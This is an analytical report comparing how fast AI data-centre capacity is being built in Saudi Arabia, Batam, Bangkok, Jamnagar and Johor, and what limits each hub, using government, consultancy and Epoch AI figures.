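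Dispersing the later phases would probably slow them down. Each new location needs its own land, substation and defences, and tunnelling takes longer than putting up a steel-framed hall. Contractors can work on several smaller sites at once, though, which saves time. Khazna has long experience of that, since its 25 existing data centres average only about 10 to 14 MW each. But 4 GW would take 40 buildings the size of the two it has just finished.

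## How much of Saudi Arabia's planned capacity exists?

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of live capacity in early 2026 by its government's count, about as much as the UAE, and a further 3.4 GW planned. About 12% of the combined total therefore exists. The share is far lower for Humain, the state-backed AI company behind most of the largest plans. Humain aims to have 1,900 MW by 2030, but its Nvidia-based cloud had only 1.1 MW running in September 2026. Humain also runs other AI systems whose size it has not disclosed.

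### Live capacity since 2021

Most of the yearly figures come from the government. In *Saudi Arabia Ranks Second Globally in Data Center Market Attractiveness* (2026), the Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology says the country has more than 60 data centres and gives their combined capacity for three dates. Sharikat Mubasher, a Saudi business news site, reports an earlier ministry figure for 2025. Barakat gives an independent count for the first quarter of 2025.

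| Date | Live capacity, MW | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 68 | Ministry |
| First quarter of 2025 | 222 | Barakat |
| Early 2025 | 300 | Ministry, in Sharikat Mubasher |
| End of 2025 | 440 | Ministry |
| First quarter of 2026 | 467 | Ministry |

The two counts for early 2025 may differ because the ministry's includes cooling. Barakat specifies IT power, while the ministry doesn't say what it measures. The ministry's 300 MW is 1.35 times Barakat's 222 MW, a ratio close to a typical PUE. If the same ratio still holds, the 467 MW would be about 345 MW of IT power.

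There are other reasons to treat the ministry's figures with some caution. It claimed that Saudi Arabia's 300 MW was 86% of the Middle East's capacity, which would leave less than 50 MW for the rest of the region. Knight Frank counted over 376 MW in the UAE alone a few months later. Saudi Gazette's *Riyadh data center capacity surpasses 114 MW* (2025) also gives a surprisingly low figure for the capital, which Barakat describes as one of the country's two main locations. If the ministry's total grew steadily during the year, Riyadh had only about 30% of it in August 2025.

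According to the ministry's figures, Saudi Arabia has added about 94 MW a year since the end of 2021 and doubled its capacity roughly every 18 months. It added about 167 MW in the year to early 2026, but Johor added more than three times as much in the year to mid-2026.

The total has probably risen since, although the ministry still gave the first-quarter figure in *Saudi Arabia Reshapes the Future of the Digital Economy* (2026) in August. Amazon said that month that its Saudi cloud region was on track to launch by the end of the year, according to The National (2026). Barakat expected three Microsoft data centres to open in 2026 too.

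### How much is under construction?

Judging by individual projects, roughly 300 to 550 MW of Humain's capacity may be under construction or close to it. The low end is 100 MW at Neom, a development on the Red Sea coast, plus up to 200 MW at two sites that Humain started in 2025. The high end adds a 250 MW design-and-build contract that may partly cover the same buildings. Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026) reports that Humain raised this contract from 50 MW in August, and that the contractor will build the extra 200 MW in phases.

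The broader figure of 3.4 GW of planned capacity, for the second quarter of 2026, comes from the business news service Asharq Business, as cited in IT Business Net's newswire article *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026). That figure must leave out much of what Humain has announced, since Humain's largest campus alone is meant to reach 6 GW.

### The main plans

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), set up Humain in May 2025. Humain aims for 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026).

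Sources disagree about the national target for 2030. *Saudi Arabia's AI race puts power infrastructure to the test* (Al-Kinani, 2026) gives 3 GW by 2030 and 6.9 GW by 2034, but IT Business Net gives only 1.5 GW by 2030, which is less than Humain's own target. The government may have raised its target, or the two figures may cover different things.

| Plan | Announced | Size, MW | Original date | State in late 2026 |
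|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's first sites, Riyadh and Dammam | August 2025 | Up to 200 | Second quarter of 2026 | Construction began in 2025; no confirmed opening at full size |
| Humain and Nvidia | May 2025 | Up to 500 | 2030 | 1.1 MW running |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | 2025 | Up to 1,000 | 2030 | First systems running, size undisclosed |
| Humain and Qualcomm | 2025 | 200 | Start in 2026 | First customer signed up, size undisclosed |
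| Humain and xAI | November 2025 | 500 | – | Framework agreement |
| Humain and center3 | December 2025 | Up to 1,000 | – | Joint venture agreed |
| Humain and Together AI | August 2026 | 250 | – | Announced |
| Humain's Al-Saad campus | By May 2026 | 6,000 | November 2029 | First 100 MW out to tender |
| DataVolt's Neom campus | February 2025 | 1,500 | 2028 | First 100 MW under construction |

These sizes can't be added together, because many of the deals probably cover the same capacity. A single hall could appear under its builder, its chip supplier and its tenant. The agreements with chip suppliers (Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm) total 1.7 GW, and those with customers and site partners (xAI, center3, Together AI and DataVolt, counting only Humain's 100 MW at Neom) total 1.85 GW. Each total is close to Humain's 1.9 GW target for 2030.

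The table leaves out one deal because its size was given in chips rather than megawatts. Amazon (2025) said that it and Humain planned to deploy up to 150,000 AI chips in a Saudi data centre, some from Nvidia and some designed by Amazon. All 150,000 would need roughly 200 MW if Amazon's chips used as much power as Nvidia's.

### What Humain has running

Humain almost certainly missed the opening date for its first two sites. Reuters' *Saudi's Humain to launch data centers with US chips in early 2026* (2025) reported that work had begun in Riyadh and Dammam and that each site would launch in the second quarter of 2026 with up to 100 MW. At the end of August 2026, Humain presented something much smaller at a technology fair in Riyadh.

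The Nvidia-based cloud was the only system with a stated size. *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA-powered AI Cloud in Saudi Arabia* (Ismail, 2026) reports that it had 1.1 MW in operation and that customers were using more than 90% of it. Given the power that Nvidia's 72-chip racks need, 1.1 MW can run at most about 800 chips. Nvidia announced in May 2025 that the first phase would have 18,000.

AMD (2026) said its chips were also serving Humain's customers, but not how many there were or how much power they used. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) adds that Adobe is moving some of its AI work onto Humain's Qualcomm chips. The AMD and Qualcomm systems could be larger than the Nvidia one, but Humain is keen on publicity and would probably have announced it if either had reached 100 MW.

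In September, Humain announced plans to expand the Nvidia cloud from 1.1 MW to 35.1 MW by 2027. In October it announced up to 84 MW of additional capacity with Nvidia, or about 27,000 chips, the first of which are due to be installed before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) says 50 MW of this is for an unnamed American customer. The other 34 MW exactly matches the expansion announced in September, so the October figure probably includes it.

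### Al-Saad, Neom and center3

Humain's largest project is still at the contracting stage. MEED Projects' *Humain* entry describes a 24-square-kilometre site at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh, with six plots of 1 GW each. In May 2026 the entry listed progress as zero and the completion date as November 2029. That date is implausible, because Humain expects to have only 1.9 GW across Saudi Arabia by 2030.

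Humain chose a contractor for the campus's infrastructure in September, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). In October, Humain invited bids for a first 100 MW building, with an option to expand to 200 MW, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). If Humain awards that contract in early 2027 and construction takes 18 months, as at Stargate UAE, the building would be finished in the second half of 2028.

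DataVolt, a Saudi developer, is further ahead at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city. Construction has started on a 360 MW first phase, and Humain is a partner in 100 MW of it, according to NEOM's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026). That 100 MW is due in 2028. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the original agreement, from February 2025, had the 1.5 GW campus operating by then. The 100 MW now due that year is 7% of the campus, although the agreement may have meant only a first phase.

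DataVolt is trying to shorten the schedule, according to *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026). It also has a likely tenant in the AI cloud company Nebius, which has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

The third large partner, center3, is the data-centre arm of the telecoms group stc. Barakat lists it among the leading companies in the existing market, so it has experience that Humain lacks. According to Saudi Compute, an anonymous website, center3's joint venture with Humain would start with 250 MW. Neither company seems to have announced the start of construction.

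Delays in Saudi Arabia began before Humain existed. In 2022 another developer, Quantum Switch Tamasuk, planned to build 300 MW at six locations by 2026, according to MEED's *Data centre activity soars in Saudi Arabia*. That is equal to three-quarters of the capacity the whole country added between 2021 and early 2026. Barakat still describes the company as planning large facilities. More recent plans by other companies are smaller. The ministry's *LEAP 2026 Day Two* (2026) mentions a $1.2 billion expansion that would raise the capacity owned by Al-Moammar Information Systems, Humain's contractor, to 192 MW, and a 65 MW development due by 2033.

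### Why so little exists yet

The main reason is that work has barely started at most of the sites. Humain is only a year and a half old, and it announced most of its large partnerships in late 2025 or 2026. Johor's 4.2 GW total is about the same as Saudi Arabia's, but 26% of it is live because developers there started earlier.

A late start is only part of the explanation. The UAE's campus dates from the same month as Humain and already has two finished buildings, but Khazna was an established operator, while Humain had to build up an organisation first.

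Grid connections are probably the next constraint. Running 1.9 GW of computers at full load with a PUE of 1.4 would take about 7% of the electricity the Saudi grid delivers, so the total supply should be manageable. Al-Kinani reports that the country may need another 2.5 to 5 GW of generating capacity by 2030, which fits the higher national target of 3 GW. Getting the power to a particular site is harder. IT Business Net reports that tenders for a large supply point and two substations for Humain ran in the first half of 2026, and that transformers take two to four years to arrive. On that timetable, the equipment would be ready between 2028 and 2030.

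Money is also becoming tighter. The building contract at Al-Saad is worth about $10 million per megawatt, so 1.9 GW would cost around $19 billion, excluding chips. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the country needs up to $42 billion, including $32 billion of debt, to deliver about half of its announced capacity by 2030. PIF wants its companies to rely less on state money, according to Hancock. Humain is seeking $2.5 billion for a new data-centre fund, plans to list its shares by 2029, and has a SAR11 billion ($2.9 billion) partnership with the investment firm Blackstone. These sums would pay for only a small part of the programme.

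Supply chains and a lack of construction and operating expertise also limit growth, according to Barakat, as does the need for PIF to approve large projects. *Saudi data centre executives prioritise AI capacity amid rising demand* (Diaaeddine, 2026) reports a survey in which 85% of Saudi and Emirati executives cited construction delays as a concern for their spending plans, compared with 66% worldwide.

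American chip licences held Humain back at first, but they can't be why its Nvidia cloud is still so small. In August 2025 its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said its chip purchases depended on American approval (Capacity, *How Humain plans to use US chips*, 2025). The approval came that November (Fortune, 2025). Saudi Compute puts Humain's allocation at 35,000 Nvidia chips, which would need about 50 MW.

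The war with Iran probably contributed to the missed second-quarter opening. It may do more harm by putting off foreign customers after the attacks on Amazon's sites. But it does not explain why Humain did not invite bids for the first building at Al-Saad until October.

### Is Humain on track?

Humain says it is on schedule. It told Bloomberg in September that the war had not changed its timeline, and AMD says their joint venture "remains on track" for up to 1 GW by 2030. Humain also says that demand exceeds what it can supply. Middle East AI News accepts this, noting that every cluster so far has opened with large customers already signed up, but it calls current capacity "a far cry" from the targets. A 1.1 MW cluster running at 90% is weak evidence that customers would fill one a thousand times larger.

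Humain's dated plans leave most of its 2030 target of 1.9 GW to be built in 2029 and 2030. It expects another 84 MW with Nvidia to start arriving in late 2026, up to 250 MW with AMD from the second half of 2027, and 100 MW at Oxagon in 2028. Al-Saad could add 100 to 200 MW that year. If all of this opened on time and none of it overlapped, Humain would have roughly 530 to 630 MW at the end of 2028. It would then have to add about 650 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030. Johor added about 549 MW in its best year so far, with many developers building at once. Humain is more likely to miss its 2030 target by a year or two than to meet it, and its 2034 target would require adding more than 1 GW a year.

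### Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain

Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain probably have little capacity between them. Al-Kinani says Saudi Arabia's 467 MW is 47% of the total for the Middle East and North Africa, which implies a regional total of about 990 MW in early 2026 (the article's summary says 2023, apparently by mistake). Subtracting Saudi Arabia's capacity and at least 400 MW in the UAE leaves no more than about 130 MW for these three countries and the rest of the region. This limit is rough because the regional and Emirati figures come from different counts.

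## Which other new hubs are growing, and how fast?

None of the other new hubs has grown nearly as fast as Johor so far. Batam has gone from almost no live capacity to about 72 MW, possibly less. Bangkok has 134 MW and added only 25 MW in the year to mid-2026, though it now has more capacity under construction than Johor. Jamnagar, in western India, has a lease for the first 168 MW of a planned 3 GW but no confirmed live capacity.

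| | Batam | Bangkok and the eastern seaboard | Jamnagar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live around 2021 | Probably close to zero | No comparable figure | Probably zero |
| Live in 2026 | Up to about 72 MW | 134 MW | None confirmed |
| Under construction | No full count | 859 MW | No count |
| A large project | DayOne's Kabil campus, 240 MW | Digital Edge's Chonburi campus, 100 MW | Reliance's campus, 3 GW |
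| Its state | Being built; due to start running in 2026 | Due in late 2026 | Land secured; first phase announced |
| Main limit | Power and water | Local grid, and perhaps demand | Little built yet |

Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast, and Brazil are missing from the table because the market counts behind it don't cover them.

### Batam's first 72 MW

Most of Batam's live capacity is on one DayOne campus that Oracle rents at Nongsa Digital Park. Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* (2026) estimates that the campus's first two buildings had 33 MW in operation in May 2025 and that a third raised the total to 72 MW in April 2026. That would be enough for the equivalent of 84,000 H100s.

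The 2025 figure is probably too high. DC Byte counted only 8 MW live on the whole island in mid-2025, and JLL's *Batam* (2025) reported in August that DayOne had 5 MW in operation. Epoch AI based its date for the 33 MW on Oracle's launch of a cloud region and on images in which both buildings looked complete, but Oracle could have launched with a few finished halls in otherwise empty buildings.

The evidence for 72 MW is better. DayOne itself gives that figure, and its April 2026 video appears to show cooling fans running on all three buildings. But fans can run on a partly fitted-out building, so some of the 72 MW may not be live yet.

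An official at BP Batam, the agency that manages the island's development, said in late September that two data centres were running and that he hoped two more would be by the end of the year (Widodo 2026, *Empat Data Center Kejar Operasi*). Baxtel's directory *Batam Data Center Market* lists one of the two he described as running, Golden Digital Gateway, as still under construction. The two he hoped would open are both in the Kabil industrial estate. DayOne is building a second campus there, which Baxtel lists at 240 MW. NeutraDC Nxera is building a site that will open with 18 MW and could grow to 54 MW, according to Developing Telecoms' *NeutraDC Nxera Batam tops off Tier III hyperscale data centre*.

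NeutraDC's 18 MW would bring Batam to about 90 MW at the end of 2026, close to the 94 MW Johor had at the end of 2023. The Batam figure excludes any capacity at DayOne's new campus. DC Byte suggested in 2025 that Batam could follow the path Johor had taken three years earlier, and so far that looks about right.

### Why Johor pulled ahead

DayOne has built on both sides of Singapore, which allows a fairly direct comparison. The table uses Epoch AI's dates for both campuses.

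| | Nusajaya, Johor | Nongsa, Batam |
|---|---|---|
| Land clearing began | June 2023 | July 2022 |
| First buildings running | 50 MW after 18 months | Up to 33 MW after 34 months |
| Next stage running | 240 MW after 31 months | Up to 72 MW after 45 months |

DayOne started in Batam eleven months earlier and opened there five months later. It may have spent part of the delay waiting for a customer, since DC Byte's timeline appears to date Batam's first deal with a large cloud company to 2024.

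Construction also seems slower than in Johor, where builders have had far more practice. NeutraDC Nxera broke ground in June 2024, so even if it opens this year, it will have taken about 30 months to deliver 18 MW. Brightray built a data centre at Sedenak in Johor in eight months using prefabricated steel modules, according to DC Byte.

**Power** will probably be the largest difference between Johor and Batam from now on. Johor can draw on the whole peninsular grid, whereas Batam is an island with its own utility, PLN Batam. In April 2026, PLN Batam agreed to supply DayOne's Kabil campus with 511 megavolt-amperes, or about 450 MW, which DayOne calls Indonesia's largest power agreement for a data centre. In July, PLN Batam signed a contract for two new gas plants with a combined capacity of 300 MW, according to RRI's *Batam Secures 300 MW Power Boost to Support Industrial Growth* (2026). Even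 if both plants supplied only data centres, they would cover only two-thirds of the power agreed for DayOne.

PLN Batam's president director says that supply is adequate for customers of this size (VOI's *Largest PJBTL Signature for Data Center, PLN Ready to Supply 511 MVA*). That could well be true for the first few years, because new sites draw much less than their contracts allow, but it is harder to believe for everything developers have announced. Firmus, an Australian company, plans a 360 MW campus in Batam and says it has access to 170,000 Nvidia chips through 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia-backed Firmus will build a 360MW AI data centre in Indonesia*). The plan may overlap with DayOne's, since a 450 MW contract would support 360 MW of IT power at a PUE of 1.25, but the match could be a coincidence.

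**Water** is a tighter limit in Batam than in Johor. Global Voices' *AI-ready data centers are booming in Indonesia but water woes loom* (2026) cites an estimate by the researcher Rezza Aji Pratama that nine data centres proposed for Nongsa would need 285 MW of power and 29 million litres of water a day, more than the treated water Johor has approved for 19 data centres. Pratama's estimate may be high, because a site with 285 MW of IT power that just met Johor's efficiency limit would use about 12 million litres a day. But DayOne's Nongsa campus uses evaporative cooling towers, which need a lot of water. *Batam data center expansion threatens water, electricity supplies* (Fadli, 2026) also describes Batam's water and electricity as limited, with at least 16 new data centres on the way.

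Land has not limited growth. Nongsa is preparing more plots, and neighbouring Bintan has a 700-hectare site where the operator DCI plans a first phase of about 500 MW. Johor's industrial parks, by contrast, are nearly full.

**Fibre** probably explains little of the gap either. A new 50 km cable from Singapore reached Nongsa on 20 July 2026 and will carry data across in under two milliseconds, according to Gan's *Speech By Deputy Prime Minister and Minister for Trade and Industry* (2026). BTW Media notes that its owners had planned to open it in late 2025, and CNA's *‘New digital corridor’* (2026) gave September 2026 as the new date. Oracle still launched its cloud region more than a year before the cable landed.

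The evidence on approvals is mixed. Investors have complained about Indonesia's permits, but BP Batam handles land and licences in one place, and its head promises "integrated permit acceleration" in The Jakarta Post's *BP Batam, PLN sign deal to power city's second hyperscale data center* (2026). An industry source quoted in Newswav's *Southeast Asia’s data centre boom reshapes regional tech landscape* blames Indonesia's slower growth mainly on unreliable, coal-heavy power, uncertain grid access and slow approval of renewable energy. The source is describing the whole country, though, and Batam's new power plants will burn gas.

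Batam is also easy to miss in national statistics. APSN (2026) reports Cushman & Wakefield figures that put Indonesia at 321 MW live at the end of 2025, with 186 MW under construction and 901 MW planned. The under-construction and planned figures match what the firm's next report implies for Jakarta alone, so the national total seems to exclude Batam.

### Thailand: a building boom that has barely opened

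Bangkok's live capacity grew from 109 MW in mid-2025 to 134 MW in mid-2026, by Cushman & Wakefield's counts. At that rate it would double in about three years and four months, while Johor's doubled in the latest year. No comparable figure exists for 2020 or 2021, but the market was small. Customers took up only 25 MW in all of Thailand in 2022, compared with 113 MW in Malaysia, according to Knight Frank's *Malaysia Data Centre Research Report 2023* (2023).

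Construction has grown much faster. Caillavet reported that Bangkok had 46 MW under construction at the start of 2025 and 169 MW six months later. By mid-2026, according to Foo, it had 859 MW under construction, more than six times its live capacity. Johor's 602 MW under construction is only about half its live capacity.

The consultancy Arizton calls Thailand the region's fastest-growing data-centre market, according to *Southeast Asia is planning four times the data centre capacity it runs* (Stan, 2026). That fairly describes the capacity builders have started, but not yet the capacity they have opened.

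Knight Frank's *Data Centres* (2026) forecasts 216 MW for Bangkok in 2026 and 402 MW in 2027. On the 2027 forecast, less than a third of the capacity now under construction will have opened by then. Reaching 216 MW by the end of this year would take another 82 MW in six months, almost four times what opened in the previous six. One campus could supply most of that, since Digital Edge's *Thailand* schedules its 100 MW site in Chonburi, on the eastern seaboard, for the fourth quarter of 2026.

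The sites already running on the eastern seaboard are small. Aurora Energy Research's *Powering the Digital Economy* (2026) maps three Amazon sites of 10 MW each and a 20 MW site run by Supernap. It also puts Thai data-centre demand at "~1GW today", which can't be the actual load if Bangkok has only 134 MW live. Live capacity and capacity under construction total 993 MW, so Aurora may be counting both.

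Thailand has plenty of power stations, so the grid around the new sites is more likely to limit growth. The state utility is spending about $1 billion to add 1.15 GW of transmission capacity on the eastern seaboard in 2026 and 2027. With a PUE of 1.4, the 859 MW under construction would need 1.2 GW at full load, which the upgrade would roughly cover even if all of it were on the seaboard. But Aurora projects that the area will eventually have about 4 GW of data centres. The government offers developers up to eight years of corporate tax exemption if they build elsewhere, compared with five on the seaboard, but few have accepted so far.

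### Are customers using the new space?

Vacancy rates suggest that finding customers is harder in Bangkok and Jakarta than in Johor. The figures below come from Knight Frank's *Data Centre Atlas* (2026). The last column multiplies the vacancy rate by all live capacity, which gives an upper limit on vacant capacity because the rate covers only colocation space.

| Market | Live, MW | Colocation vacancy | Empty at most, MW |
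|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 1,110 | 0.7% | 8 |
| Mumbai | 774 | 4.8% | 37 |
| Singapore | 1,118 | 5.0% | 56 |
| Jakarta | 316 | 20.5% or 22.5% | 65–71 |
| Hyderabad | 151 | 21.7% | 33 |
| Bangkok | 136 | 23.3% | 32 |

The atlas gives two different rates for Jakarta and omits Batam. The closest substitute for Batam is JLL's finding in August 2025 that customers were fully using only about 6 MW at Nongsa.

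Bangkok's vacancy rate may have risen over the past year. Cushman & Wakefield reported that it fell from 24% to 16% in the first half of 2025. If the two firms' figures are comparable, which is doubtful, customers have since taken only about half of the space that opened. But the market is so small that a single 20 MW hall opening empty would raise the rate by more than ten percentage points.

Johor's 0.7% also makes the contrast look larger than it is, because customers there usually lease capacity before a hall opens and leave much of it idle at first.

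A 23% vacancy rate does not prove that Thailand is overbuilding. Large cloud companies may have already reserved much of the 859 MW, and colocation vacancy does not include anything they build for themselves. But if developers are building most of it without customers, the 32 MW of empty space is a warning, because it is more than Bangkok added in the past year.

### Jamnagar, Visakhapatnam and Brazil

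India already has a large data-centre industry. Knight Frank's *India Data Centre Market Update* (2025) counts about 1,620 MW live across seven cities, almost half of it in Mumbai. Neither Jamnagar nor Visakhapatnam is among the seven.

Reliance, India's largest conglomerate, plans a 3 GW campus at Jamnagar. In January 2025, Data Center Knowledge's *India's Reliance Is Building Massive 3GW Data Center* described the project as being built. Almost a year and a half later, Meta agreed to lease a first phase of 168 MW, less than 6% of the planned capacity, according to Blackridge Research's *Meta and Reliance Industries Strike Deal for 168 MW AI Data Center*.

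It is unclear how much Reliance has built. Baxtel's *Reliance* lists the campus as planned, with land secured, and Data Center Map's *Meta Jamnagar* lists Meta's phase as "announced" in June 2026. Directories can lag behind events, so construction may be further along. If Meta's phase took 19 months from announcement to the end of construction, as the first buildings of Stargate UAE did, it would be finished in early 2028. Power and water may be less of a problem than in Batam, since the campus is planned to use renewable energy and desalinated seawater.

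Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend about $15 billion over five years on a gigawatt-scale AI hub in Visakhapatnam. Visakhapatnam and Jamnagar are both new locations for the industry, and how fast each grows will depend largely on a single company's schedule.

Brazil is harder to compare because Knight Frank's atlas covers no city in South America, and the 75 sites in Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* (2026) are all in North America, Europe and Asia. Brazil has an established market around São Paulo, and TikTok announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará in December 2025. The gaps in the two sources reflect where their publishers look, and are little evidence of how much Brazil has built. Anyone who relied on Epoch AI's directory to find large AI sites would miss a Brazilian one.

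### Many medium-sized sites or one very large one

Thailand's growth is spread over many projects, so a delay at one would matter less than a delay at Jamnagar, which would hold back everything there. Thailand has 859 MW under construction, more than eight times the size of Digital Edge's campus, so a year's delay at a campus that size would hold back about an eighth of the total.

A very large project can quickly overtake a spread-out market even if only a small part of it gets built. Meta's 168 MW at Jamnagar, for example, would exceed all the capacity now live in Bangkok. The size and date of the first phase are therefore more useful for forecasting than the headline figure of 3 GW.

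Batam is moving from the first pattern towards the second. Its earlier projects were mostly small, such as NeutraDC's 18 MW project and a 24 MW site that BW Digital plans to open in early 2027. The consultancy BMI put the island's whole pipeline at just over 400 MW, TechNode Global reported. DayOne's Kabil campus alone would be more than half of that, and Firmus's plan would be almost as large as the entire pipeline. Whether Batam keeps following Johor's path depends mainly on those two companies and on how much power PLN Batam can deliver to them.

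## Which host has grown fastest, and what sets the pace?

Johor has grown fastest, adding about 400 MW a year since the end of 2023, at least four times as much as any other new hub. Its individual sites have not gone up unusually quickly, though. DayOne's Nusajaya campus took 40 months to reach 473 MW, while three large American sites reached 400 to 500 MW in 13 to 24 months. Johor grew fast mainly because it had spare power and customers who signed up before the halls opened, so many companies could build there at once. Some of those customers are Chinese, and an American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts how much computing power data centres can supply to them.

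### The hosts on the same measures

The table uses the best available pair of counts for each host. An asterisk marks a weak figure.

| Host | Live at start, MW | Latest live, MW | Added per year, MW | Doubling time | Pipeline ÷ live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 94* (end of 2023) | 1,110 (mid-2026) | 406 | 8 months* | 2.8 |
| Saudi Arabia | 68 (end of 2021) | 467* (early 2026) | 94* | 18 months | 7.3* |
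| UAE | 208 (early 2023) | 400–550* (late 2026) | 55–98* | 30–45 months* | 9–13* |
| Batam | 8 (mid-2025) | 72* (April 2026) | about 80* | 3 months* | 5.6* |
| Bangkok | 109 (mid-2025) | 134 (mid-2026) | 25 | 40 months | 6.4* |
| Jamnagar | 0* | 0* | – | – | – |

The hosts' capacity figures are hard to compare. The date of Johor's first count is inferred, the Saudi figures may include cooling, and trackers disagree about the UAE. Some of Batam's 72 MW may not be running yet. The pipelines are even harder to compare, because Bangkok's includes only capacity under construction, while the UAE's includes the whole 5 GW campus, which may not all go ahead.

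The periods also differ, which favours Johor because its count starts just as growth was taking off. But even averaged from 2020, when Johor had almost nothing, its 1,110 MW comes to 170 to 200 MW a year, about twice the Saudi rate.

The figures are too uncertain to say whether Saudi Arabia or the UAE is second. If the Saudi total includes cooling, the country has added only about 70 MW of IT power a year, well within the UAE's range. Neither is growing especially fast for a large market. Mumbai, which already had a big industry, added 109 MW a year between mid-2024 and mid-2026, although Saudi Arabia added about 167 MW in its latest year. The UAE could pull ahead in 2027, when 360 MW should open at Stargate UAE and three other Khazna sites. That would still be less than the 549 MW Johor added in the year to mid-2026.

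Doubling time puts Batam first, but only because one campus opened on an island that had 8 MW.

The last column is easier to interpret as years of work. At its latest annual pace, Johor would need five to six years to build its whole pipeline. Saudi Arabia would need 20 years, and the UAE would need about 60 at the 84 MW a year it added up to mid-2025. Both Gulf countries will probably build much faster, but their plans depend on a pace that neither has yet reached.

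### Do new hubs build faster?

The next table counts months from land clearing, using Epoch AI's timelines for each site and the later Stargate UAE estimates given above. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, unless it has better evidence or the power and cooling equipment is still missing. Asterisks mark projections and dates inferred from earlier buildings.

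| Site | First operation | About 200 MW | 400–500 MW | Full planned size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Johor | 19 (50 MW) | 32 (240 MW) | 40* (473 MW) | 40* (473 MW) |
| Stargate UAE | 21* (200 MW) | 21* (200 MW) | – | about 44* (1,000 MW) |
| Abilene, Texas | 16 (103 MW) | 19 (206 MW) | 24 (412 MW) | 29* (824 MW) |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 16 (398 MW) | – | 16 (398 MW) | 49* (1,925 MW) |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 8 (239 MW) | 8 (239 MW) | 13 (490 MW) | 24* (1,531 MW) |

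The American sites were faster at every comparable size. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the most extreme case, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, went from nothing to 946 MW in the year to mid-2026, well over the 549 MW that all of Johor's developers added between them. Some of the work predated that year, because the company began with an existing building and cleared land beside it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that Abilene also had a head start, with a 200 MW substation on the site since 2022.

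Abilene, Texas, is the fairest comparison for Stargate UAE, since OpenAI is the main user of both and their buildings are almost the same size. Abilene had two buildings running after 19 months. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, should have its first two running after about 21 months, if commissioning takes three. The difference is small, given that the UAE had never built on this scale.

The size of DayOne's orders probably explains Nusajaya's slower growth better than the speed of construction does. Single buildings in Johor go up in under a year, but DayOne opened only 50 MW at first and added the rest in stages. Amazon opened seven buildings at New Carlisle at about the same time, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

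Epoch AI's range of one to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of total power relied partly on forecasts, and the dates for three of those forecasts have since passed. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW in January 2026, Colossus 2 in February and Abilene in July. Adding 20–40% for cooling to its later IT power figures puts the actual dates in about March, between April and June, and about November respectively. All three sites were about two to four months late, and they took about 25, 13 to 16, and 29 months respectively. Epoch AI (2025) concluded that gigawatt sites "can be" built in two years or less, which is right, but of these three only Colossus 2 was built that quickly.

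Stargate UAE would probably pass 1 GW of total power in the second half of 2028, more than three years after land clearing. That is near the slow end of the range for American sites. Nusajaya had about 660 MW of total power after 40 months, so it would already be among the slowest sites if DayOne were aiming for a gigawatt there.

New hubs may save time before construction starts. Developers in Texas said that planning and permits took four to six years, while Racks Central expected to go from buying land in Johor to a finished 90 MW building in about two years. But the time needed before construction also varies a lot within the United States. Cleanview, a firm that tracks American data-centre and power projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that Texas approved a 360 MW gas plant for Abilene six days after the developer, Crusoe, applied.

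Johor has therefore grown quickly because it started from a small base and is building many projects at once, each at an ordinary speed. Its capacity has doubled about every eleven months since mid-2024. This is almost as fast as the growth in the record capacity for a single AI site, which Epoch AI finds has doubled every ten months over a similar period.

### What held each host back

| Limit | Where it mattered most | Main evidence | Strength |
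|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Singapore | Two competitions drew more than 20 proposals each but released only 280 MW | Strong |
| Grid connection | Parts of the US; now Johor | Waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia; too few substations around Sedenak and Nusajaya | Strong |
| Equipment | American sites with their own power plants | Waits of up to seven years for efficient gas turbines | Fair |
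| Committed tenants | Bangkok, Jamnagar | 23% of Bangkok's colocation space is vacant; Meta has leased 168 MW of a planned 3 GW | Fair |
| Finance | Malaysia since November 2026 | Bankers say about half of financing deals have stalled | Early |
| Chips | Saudi Arabia in 2025; now Malaysia | Humain waited for American approval; new American rule | Fair |
| Security | UAE | Officials are reconsidering the layout of the remaining 4 GW | Fair |

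Saudi Arabia's biggest problem, which the table omits, is that Humain is a new company and announced most of its projects recently. Grid connections and finance have therefore had little time to slow it.

Power seems to matter most where customers are already waiting. Cleanview reports that between 2022 and 2024 the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia rose from two years to as much as seven, and that Ohio's largest utility stopped taking requests. Johor's one-year target therefore gave it a large advantage over Northern Virginia, the world's biggest data-centre market.

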